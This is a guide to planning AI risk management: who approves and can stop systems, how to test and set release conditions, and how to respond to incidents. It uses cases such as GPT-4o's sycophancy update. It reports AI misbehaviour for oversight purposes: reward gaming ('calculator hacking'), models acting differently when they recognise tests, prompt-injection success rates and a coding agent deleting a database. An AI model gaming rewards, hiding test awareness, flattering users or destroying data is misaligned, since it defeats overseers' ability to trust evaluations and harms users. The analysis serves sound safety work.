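The standard way to estimate the chance of a rare disaster is to break it into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues note that researchers have done this for cyberattacks, where they have an agreed list of the steps attackers take and decades of records. For loss of control over an AI system, researchers have no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe has yet happened, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

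Small disagreements about the probability of each step also multiply into large ones. If a disaster needs five steps, and experts can say only that each has a chance of between 1 and 10 percent, the chance of the disaster is between one in ten billion and one in 100,000. A record without catastrophes doesn't narrow this range much. If a developer had released 100 models without a catastrophe, and the risk were the same each time, that risk could still be about 3 percent per release.

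This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but it doesn't excuse a company from setting a tolerance. Unlike an estimate, a tolerance is a decision, so a company can set a limit of one in 100,000 before it knows how to measure the risk. It would then have to admit that it doesn't have the evidence to tell whether a model meets the limit, which may be why companies prefer words like "acceptable".

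When nobody can justify a probability estimate, engineers can still limit the damage. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that don't need one, such as making a system stronger than necessary, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. Ordinary deployers can use these strategies too. For example, the bus company's IT staff can quickly check whether the coding agent has access to the backups, even though nobody can tell the web manager how likely next month's version is to delete something.

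## Assigning responsibility and the power to stop

The bus company's limit on false refund promises will have no effect unless someone counts the promises and someone else can refuse to launch if there are too many. The plan should identify both people by name or post, because "management" doesn't tell staff whom to call when a problem arises at the weekend.

| Role | Duty | For the email tool |
|---|---|---|
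| Owner | Keeps the plan current and makes sure its checks happen | Office manager |
| Reviewer | Looks for failures the plan has missed and puts objections in writing | Head of the payments desk |
| Approver | Decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and signs the release | Operations director |
| Anyone who can stop it | Switches the system off without asking permission | Any clerk, or the duty controller when the office is closed |
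| Incident lead | Runs the response when something goes wrong | Claims manager |

The people at the launch meeting could not decide who may switch the email tool off at the weekend. It should be the duty controller, because a controller is at the depot whenever buses are running and already deals with breakdowns. But controllers never use the tool, so they need their own login and half a page of instructions.

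The owner shouldn't also lead the response to a serious incident, because they will be busy explaining how it happened and may understate how serious it was.

### Why the builder should not approve

The office manager chose the email tool, promised shorter waits and wrote the plan, so when five of the 200 test emails fail in June, the manager has the most to lose from a delay. The manager is also badly placed to spot gaps in the plan. Someone who wrote "clerks check refunds against the ticket" knows what they meant, and won't notice that it leaves out what to do when the customer has lost the ticket.

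The second person to sign a safety plan may not give an independent opinion. A head of payments who reports to the office manager could harm their own career by objecting. A reviewer who has no time to try the tool can judge only the manager's written account of it. A second signature can also make both people less careful, because each relies on the other. It helps if each person signs a different statement. The owner confirms that the tests took place, the reviewer lists the failures they looked for, and the approver names the remaining risks they accept.

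The approver also needs enough authority to make unpopular decisions. The operations director can tell marketing to take down the posters about faster replies, which a junior compliance officer probably can't do.

### Disputes, deadlock and absence

In an interview with Microsoft, Zunger describes a problem that the security and privacy teams each leave to the other, and he calls the boundaries between teams "a factory of nasty incidents". Suppose the bus company's tool puts one customer's address in a reply to another. IT thinks the clerk should have caught it, and the clerks think the software is broken. Both are partly right, but neither fixes the problem, so it happens again.

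So that problems aren't dropped, whoever first learns of one stays responsible for it until another named person accepts it in writing. If nobody has accepted it by the end of the next day, the operations director assigns it to someone. Whoever is responsible doesn't have to fix the problem alone, but does have to make sure that somebody fixes it.

The plan should also cover what happens if the owner and the reviewer can't agree. Each could write a paragraph for the approver, who decides within two working days and keeps both paragraphs on file. A new system stays off until the approver decides. A system already in use keeps running during the disagreement, so approval should expire after a set period, such as a year, unless the approver renews it.

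If a new system stays off until the reviewer replies, the reviewer can block it by never replying. The plan should send overdue reviews to a deputy and never treat silence as consent. Every role needs a deputy, and the approver's deputy must not be the system's owner. Otherwise, an office manager standing in for the operations director could approve their own tool.

Larger organisations often make a committee responsible for approvals. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) includes advice to draw its members from legal, security, data, product and business teams, and to have it define who decides what and where to take disputes. A committee is good at hearing objections, but it can't always meet at short notice, so individuals still need the power to stop a system.

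### The power to stop

An AI tool should be easier to stop than to restart. At the bus company, any clerk may switch the email tool off, but only the operations director may allow it back on. After an unnecessary stop, staff spend an afternoon writing replies by hand, whereas a tool that has begun misapplying the refund rules can produce a hundred bad drafts in a day if nobody stops it.

Permission to switch the tool off is useless if the duty controller can't do it. A few times a year, somebody should ask the controller to switch it off on a quiet evening and time how long it takes. This test can reveal problems such as an expired password before an emergency.

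Some systems are dangerous to stop without a replacement. If the company uses AI to decide which buses have their brakes inspected first, and a mechanic switches it off, the garage needs another way to choose. The plan could specify a return to the old fixed schedule, a copy of which hangs on the wall.

People also need to feel able to use their power to stop the tool. If a clerk is told off for stopping it over a false alarm, others may not stop it when they should. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. For agents like that, a company has to rely on limiting their permissions.

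### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large organisations often divide these duties into three "lines of defence". Operating teams run a system and manage its risks. A risk oversight function, which may include compliance and security staff, sets rules and challenges the operating teams. Internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs, and reports to the board so that managers can't suppress its findings.

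In a hospital group with sixty AI systems, the radiology department would own the plan for its scan-reading tool. A central risk office would review the plan and keep the inventory. An internal auditor might pick five plans a year and check whether the weekly sampling they require took place.

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, research and product teams are the first line, risk and compliance specialists oversee them as the second, and internal audit checks both as the third. He argues that this could expose gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives. Helping the board may matter most at a frontier developer, where directors would otherwise learn about an AI model's dangers mainly from the people who want to release it.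 METR's longer template similarly divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and assurance.

The main criticism comes from banking, where the model was already common before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI developer could easily repeat this, since delaying a successful AI system also delays a great deal of revenue.

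At AI developers, the people who best understand a model's dangers are often the ones making it safer, so one small team may build a safeguard, test it and advise on whether it is good enough. If the company moves all these experts into oversight, the builders lose their expertise, but if it moves none of them, the overseers may not understand what they are approving. One compromise is for safety researchers to review only models and safeguards they didn't work on.

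### An organisation of ten people

A company with ten employees can't have three separate lines of defence, but it can still make the owner and the approver different people and have someone from outside do the checking.

Take a lettings agency that uses AI to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. The failure that matters most is a message about a smell of gas that ends up below a dripping tap. Ruth, who runs the office, set up the tool. Owen is one of the agency's two owners, and Helen manages a similar agency in the next town. The part of the plan about responsibility could be this short:

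> Ruth owns the repairs tool and keeps this plan up to date. Owen decides whether we use it. Anyone can switch it off, but only Owen can allow it back on. If he is away, it stays off until he returns. If something goes wrong, Owen leads the response, or Ruth does if we can't reach him. Before we start, and every six months after that, Helen picks 30 old messages, checks how the tool ranked them and sends her findings to both owners. Staff can ring Helen about anything that worries them.

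Helen should choose the messages herself, because Ruth might unconsciously choose ones that the tool handles well. Ruth has to remove names and addresses first. In return, Ruth could check Helen's system, although friends who review each other's work may become lenient. A paid consultant would avoid that problem, provided it isn't the one who sold the agency the tool. Either reviewer would only advise. If Helen finds a message about a gas leak in the wrong place and Owen does nothing, her written findings at least make sure that his co-owner knows.

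### Who decides at frontier developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to deploy and which residual risks to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a launch by delaying its advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles its disagreements.

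OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, used to sit on that committee, where he would have reviewed his own decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that he left it and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, became its chair. For Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk.

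At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the directors. The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. This exception is sensible because a company that wants to launch would find it convenient to argue that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

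The officer has a lot of power for one person, approving decisions about models, interpreting the policy and receiving reports of violations. According to AI Productivity, the post passed in 2024 from the chief technology officer to the chief science officer, both co-founders. Because both were technical leaders, the roles of building models and approving them were not very separate. Anthropic partly compensates by commissioning an outside review about once a year, but the review assesses whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

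Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. The people who write the recommendation to them must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh it. The approvers must also judge whether those people made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This duty is worth copying, because an approver who reads only the conclusion can't tell how thorough the investigation was.

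| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated procedure, but the board and trust must approve some reports |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision | Executive officers or their delegates | No stated procedure, but the board and internal audit have oversight |

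Google's framework is much vaguer. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the residual risk, without identifying that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not making clear who may block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google (2026) partly answers this criticism elsewhere by naming Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google could add that name to the framework in one sentence.

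### Channels for staff concerns

The person who notices a skipped check is often junior, and the person who skipped it may be their manager. A plan should therefore give staff at least two people to tell, one of them outside the team's chain of command.

Of the three companies in the table, Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must have the option of sending it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, record its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary of complaints, including those that came to nothing. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, which allows them to object to claims they would not otherwise have read.

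OpenAI and Microsoft also have channels for raising concerns about their frameworks, and Microsoft's allows anonymous reports. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This lets them check whether leadership followed the recommendation.

An ordinary employer can usually handle concerns about AI through a reporting channel it already has. EU law requires most organisations with 50 or more workers to have one. The plan should set a deadline for replying to each concern, because someone who hears nothing for two months will reasonably assume that nobody is looking into it. In a very small firm, staff can rarely complain anonymously because everyone will recognise whose complaint it is, which is why the lettings agency's plan lets staff ring Helen.

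### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it.

Microsoft at first denied this. After the New York Times published Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), the company confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

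OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped a director who was leaving a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Nobody had mentioned it in the meeting. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* says OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

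The approval rule did not prevent the test, because Microsoft had the model and the users and could go ahead without the board's approval. The rule also did not ensure that anyone told OpenAI's directors. Approving the test afterwards probably made matters worse, because it suggested that a team could skip the review and get approval later.

But the rule did make the omission visible. Without it, the Indian trial would have been one more product test, and an employee who objected would have had to show that the model was dangerous, rather than just that a step was missing. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, relied on this distinction when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to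 set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Users also had no effective way to complain. Fortune (2023) quotes a post about a complaint to Microsoft, apparently from November 2022, that seemed to describe the odd behaviour for which Bing's chatbot later became famous. The service representative who answered did not know what it was about. The complaint may have had nothing to do with GPT-4, but anyone who answers customers needs to know which tests are running and whom to call.

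A stronger rule would have included a technical lock to stop anyone from connecting the model to real users until the board had released it. It would also have required someone to tell both companies' directors about a missed review within a day, and to suspend the test until the board had finished the review. The bus company can get most of this with little effort by giving the operations director the only account that can switch the email tool on, and everyone else accounts that can only switch it off.

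## Planning tests and release conditions

Only the operations director can switch on the bus company's email tool, so the plan has to require that the director first see the test results and the limits the company chose before testing.

### From risks to pass marks

Each risk in the plan needs a test if a test is possible, and each test needs a pass mark, which is the worst result the company will accept.

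The team turns a risk into a test by deciding what would provoke the failure, what a correct response looks like and how many failures to allow.

| Risk | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The tool promises a refund that isn't due | 200 old emails with known correct answers | At most 2 false promises |
| It puts one customer's details in a reply to another | 50 pairs of emails from customers with similar names | No leaks |
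| Hidden text in an email changes the draft | 40 hostile emails, each run five times | No draft follows the hidden text |
| A clerk misses an injury in the last line | 20 such emails in a practice queue | Clerks forward all 20 |
| A clerk approves a false promise | 40 drafts with planted errors in a practice queue | Clerks catch all 40 |

The last two rows test the clerks, since the plan relies on them as much as on the tool. A few risks have no useful test before launch. For example, nobody can test in June whether clerks will still read the drafts in November. The plan should state this and specify what the company will monitor instead.

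### Building the test set

Zunger tells teams to expect more testing and less coding than with traditional software. Building an AI tool that works in the two cases its builders thought of is easy, but making it cope with real users is much harder. He recommends a large library of test cases covering intended uses, confused users and attackers.

To test intended uses, the bus company can take old emails in roughly the proportions in which they arrive. A confused customer might complain about another company's bus, or write "3/4", which could mean 3 April or 4 March. A hostile customer might claim that a manager has already approved the refund.

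The company should report the results for each group separately. Suppose it tests 160 ordinary emails, 20 confused ones and 20 hostile ones, and the tool fails on six. The overall failure rate is 3 percent, but if all six emails were hostile, the tool failed on 30 percent of the hostile emails.

Zunger wants the people who wrote the policy to supply some of the test cases, because some of its meaning gets lost when it is passed to the engineers. AI can produce more cases, but people should decide the correct answer to each.

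The company should also withhold some test cases from the supplier. If the supplier sees the five emails that failed in June, it may fix only those five failures. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

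### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

A limit of two false promises is useless if one person counts two and another counts five. Before the tests, at least two people should label the same drafts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose a clerk and a colleague from the payments desk label 100 drafts that are hard to judge:

| | Colleague: fine | Colleague: false promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk: fine** | 82 | 8 |
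| **Clerk: false promise** | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 drafts, but most drafts are fine, so two people who hardly read them would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

The clerk calls 10 percent of drafts false promises and the colleague 14 percent. If they applied those labels at random, they would both say "false promise" for 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4 percent of drafts and both say "fine" for 0.90 × 0.86 = 77.4 percent. Chance alone would therefore produce 78.8 percent agreement. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

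κ = (0.88 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.43 is poor for a test that a launch depends on. The raw table also suggests poor agreement. Of the 18 drafts that at least one rater flagged, the raters agreed on only six.

Most of the 12 disagreements involve sentences such as "You should be able to get your $6 back," which the colleague counts as a promise and the clerk doesn't. They agree to count anything a customer would reasonably read as "money is coming" as a promise, and label 100 new drafts. This time both flag nine drafts, the clerk alone flags one and the colleague alone flags two, which gives a kappa of 0.84. Zunger recommends adjusting written criteria in this way until people agree with each other and with what whoever wrote them meant.

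Kappa can't detect a mistake that both people make. If neither knows that the refund rule changed in spring, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Kappa also becomes unstable when failures are very rare, so the disagreements are usually more informative than the score.

### What a clean result proves

A tool that passes all 300 of its tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses.

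The reasoning takes a few lines. If the tool fails in a share *p* of cases, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and the result a 95 percent upper limit.

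| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | False promises in 500 emails a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 |

The bus company tolerates one false promise a week, so it would need 1,500 clean tests before it could do without the clerks' checks.

Its actual limit of two failures in 200 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with two failures the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 6.3/*n*, or roughly 3 percent. A tool that only just passes could therefore make 15 false promises a week, and the clerks would have to catch 14 of them. A good tool can also fail by chance. One with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent would fail this test about one time in three, but it would produce five or more failures only about one time in twenty, so the manager can't easily blame June's result on bad luck.

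By the same arithmetic, if the clerks catch all 40 planted errors, the upper limit on the share they miss is 7.5 percent. This is just enough to support the 92 percent catch rate the company would need if the tool's true failure rate were 2.5 percent.

### When tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten emails aren't independent, so they provide little more evidence than ten tests. If all the test emails come from June, the mix is wrong for year-round use because it won't include anyone stranded by snow.

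A team needs deliberately difficult tests to find weaknesses, but can't use them to predict how many customers will get a bad reply. OpenAI built some of Astra's safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make this prediction at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the replies to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real figures.

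The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast was for a way of gaming the training reward that the researchers call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

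Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new misbehaviour at rates as low as about 0.003 percent. Ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour, by the rule of three, which is more than most deployers can run. But the bus company can run last week's emails through a new version of the tool while clerks answer customers with the old one. This would test the new version on current questions in their real proportions.

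### Red-teaming and retesting

The plan should say who will attack the system, what access they will have, how long they will spend and how many attempts they will make. The number of attempts can change the result considerably. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection still succeeded about half the time. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, so a company that tried each attack once could report that its system resisted 93 percent of them.

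Newer models do much better. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the indirect prompt injections in one of OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23 percent. Even at that rate, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a one in five chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from each attempt. In another test, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series.

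Each successful attack should become a permanent test case, so that the company can tell if the weakness comes back. The company also needs new attacks to find weaknesses it doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes retesting Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and running new rounds of automated attacks.

The team needs to retest the tool when its instructions change, just as it does for a new model. If the office manager adds "Be warmer towards unhappy customers", the tool may start offering them money, so the team should rerun the refund tests as well as check the tone. It should also run each email several times, because the quality of the tool's drafts can vary even when the email is the same.

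### Release conditions

The release conditions turn the results into a decision. Some results should block the launch outright. Others need a second opinion, because a fixed number can't settle them. The bus company could write:

> The tool stays off if it makes more than two false refund promises in the 200 test emails, if it puts one customer's details in a reply to another, or if nobody has tested it since its last change. The head of the payments desk gives a second opinion if the tool makes one or two false promises, if the labellers can't agree about a draft, or if anyone who has used the tool thinks something is wrong with it, even if they can't say what. The operations director answers each of these concerns in writing before the launch. Only the director may change a pass mark after seeing results, and he or she must record the reason.

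The clause about vague concerns is there because tests cover only the failures someone thought of, and a person who spends a day with the tool may notice another kind. The clause may look too generous, since somebody will always dislike a new tool.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because its metrics were good, even though experts were uneasy about it. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

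OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this update came to be released. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the good results over the expert testers' impressions and launched the update.

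By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The users' approval was poor evidence in this case. People tend to like sycophancy at first, so a test of whether they like the model can't be expected to catch it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals in this update, and the trial with users relied partly on the same kind of ratings. The bus company would make the same mistake if it judged its email tool by customer satisfaction, because false promises of refunds would probably raise it.

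OpenAI also thinks the problem may have been caused by a combination of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. That is a good reason to test the finished version as a whole, even if each part did well on its own.

Afterwards, OpenAI made several changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trials look good.
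- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first change is the most important, because OpenAI had previously used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, not to stop a release. But the change doesn't specify how much unease among testers is enough to stop one. If one tester's unease could stop any launch, the company would release very little. Some of the testers' worries about GPT-4o also concerned tone and style, which are partly matters of taste.

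A plan can turn this unease into a test. The team asks the testers for the replies that bothered them most, writes 30 similar prompts, and has people compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This takes a day or two. If the new version does worse, the approver can weigh that number against the others. If it doesn't, the approver can launch and keep the objection on file. With GPT-4o, a short delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since people already had a working version.

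### Early warnings and safety margins

A frontier developer needs to know that a dangerous capability is approaching before its model has it. An ordinary company can release a tool with a known failure rate and correct the mistakes, but a frontier developer can't do that with a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can run at scale. They measure substitutes for the dangerous capability, such as answering laboratory questions instead of making a pathogen. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at slower and more expensive evidence, including attacks by human experts and evaluations by outsiders, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

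The warning score must be below the danger level, and the gap between them is the safety margin. Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Better tools and prompts might add 15 points after release, and the test could be off by 5 points, so the developer should act when the model scores 40 percent.

OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. This makes sense because people could die if the company wrongly assumes that a model is harmless, whereas unnecessary safeguards only waste money and block some legitimate requests. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons.

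OpenAI did much the same with Astra's hacking ability. It tightened internal security when it determined that the model might reach the Critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Astra later became the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass tests of their behaviour before staff could use them, limited the first period of internal use, and paused any work that didn't comply with the new safeguards.

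This caution makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a threshold means when a company decides by overall judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biological tests. Graders estimated that reproducing what teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. A developer could answer by publishing a score that always triggers the stronger safeguards and using judgement only for scores below it. Disputes about whether companies honoured their thresholds are much harder to settle without such a number.

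### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. That assumption has become weaker because models increasingly recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation four times out of five when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, compared with 72 percent for the previous model. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for the previous model, so a tester who read its answers would rarely learn that it had recognised the test. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

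A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals during automated audits, it found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or of whether it made the model look better or worse.

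Two experiments suggest that the effect can go either way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent without that line. The line made little difference to the previous version. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

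Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain the shortcut experiment, where the added line hinted at the purpose by mentioning agent behaviour.

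A plan therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, but it can require the team to measure the effect. The team would run important tests both with and without clues that they are tests, and rely on the worse result if they differ. The plan can also require more realistic tests. In Williams and colleagues' work, models given real conversations showed signs of test awareness about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

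The bus company's old emails come from real customers, so the email tool has few clues that it is being tested. The web manager's coding agent is harder to test realistically because it works on a copy of the database filled with invented passengers. If the first is called "Test Passenger 1", the agent may recognise the test, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would treat the live list. More realistic names would help, but the company should still block the agent from writing to the live list, however well it does in the tests. Clerks also behave differently when they know about a test, so if the manager announces that Tuesday's queue contains planted errors, they will read that day's drafts more carefully than usual.

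## Planning the response to incidents

The bus company's tests can't cover everything customers will later write, so some failures will reach the public. The plan should set out the response in advance, because the people on duty may have only minutes to decide what to do and may never have seen the tool fail.

Suppose the supplier installs a new model version on Tuesday without telling anyone, and customers start getting emails from the tool that wrongly state that season passes are valid on the airport coach. On Thursday afternoon, a driver radios the depot about three passengers who have shown him similar emails. The clerks have noticed nothing, because the claim sounds right and the payments desk checks only refunds.

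General guidance on responding to incidents already exists. NIST revised its guide to cybersecurity incidents in April 2025. The same year, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published an *AI Incident Response Framework*, which covers attacks such as prompt injection. Both deal mainly with security, and nobody has attacked the bus company, but the steps are much the same: noticing the problem, judging how serious it is, containing it, investigating it, telling people and learning from it.

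### What counts as an incident

If 1 percent of the tool's 500 weekly refund drafts contain a false promise, clerks will catch several every week. If each one triggered a full response, the clerks would soon stop reporting them. The plan can instead treat these mistakes as expected, have the clerks keep a tally, and set a threshold. With an average of five a week, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one week in 31, and twelve or more about once every three and a half years. If the tally reaches twelve in a week, the company should assume that something has changed.

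Other events should count the first time they happen:

> An incident is any of these: a customer receives false information that could cost them money, strand them or hurt them; the tool puts one customer's details in a reply to another, even if the clerk deletes it; the tool reads or does something we have not allowed; or clerks catch 12 false refund promises in a week. Anyone may also declare an incident if they think something else is wrong.

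The deleted reply is a near miss. It does no harm, but it reveals the same fault as a real leak, and a tired clerk might not catch the next one.

### How people notice

A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like any other email. The first person to find out is often someone who has never used the tool, such as the driver. Drivers, telephone staff and customers therefore need somewhere to report a suspicious answer. The company can also count unusual words in outgoing emails. A sudden rise in replies that mention the airport might have revealed this problem on Wednesday.

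### Severity levels

| Level | At the bus company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clerk catches a serious mistake before sending it, or one customer gets a false answer that money can put right | Log it the same day; the office manager looks into it within two working days |
| 2 | Several customers get the same false answer, or clerks catch 12 false refund promises in a week | Stop using the tool for that subject within an hour; tell the incident lead the same day |
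| 3 | Someone could get hurt, personal details have reached the wrong person, or nobody knows how far the problem has spread | Switch the tool off at once; call the incident lead at any hour |

The level should depend on the worst plausible harm, because the known harm is nearly always small at first. On Thursday the company knows of three passengers, but there could be hundreds more, so it starts at level 3. Anyone may raise the level, but only the incident lead may lower it.

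### Containing the damage

The duty controller switches the tool off, and the clerks delete the drafts still waiting in their queues. This doesn't help customers who already have the email, so the controller also tells drivers to accept season passes on the airport coach until Sunday. Wrong advice continues to cause harm after the AI has stopped, and the quickest remedy may not involve the AI.

Switching the tool off is one of four options, and the plan should say when to use each. Rolling back to the previous version helps if the new version caused the problem and the supplier still offers the old one. Restricting the tool, for example by keeping it away from emails about the airport, is less disruptive but works only if the company has correctly identified what is wrong. Returning to manual work is the safest option if there are enough people to do it. If 100 refund emails arrive each day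 and the clerks can answer 60 by hand, the backlog grows by 40 a day. The plan should say which emails to answer first and when to bring in help.

Changing the settings or restoring an old version may destroy evidence, so somebody should first save the emails, the drafts, the tool's instructions, the data it read and the model version.

### Investigating an AI failure

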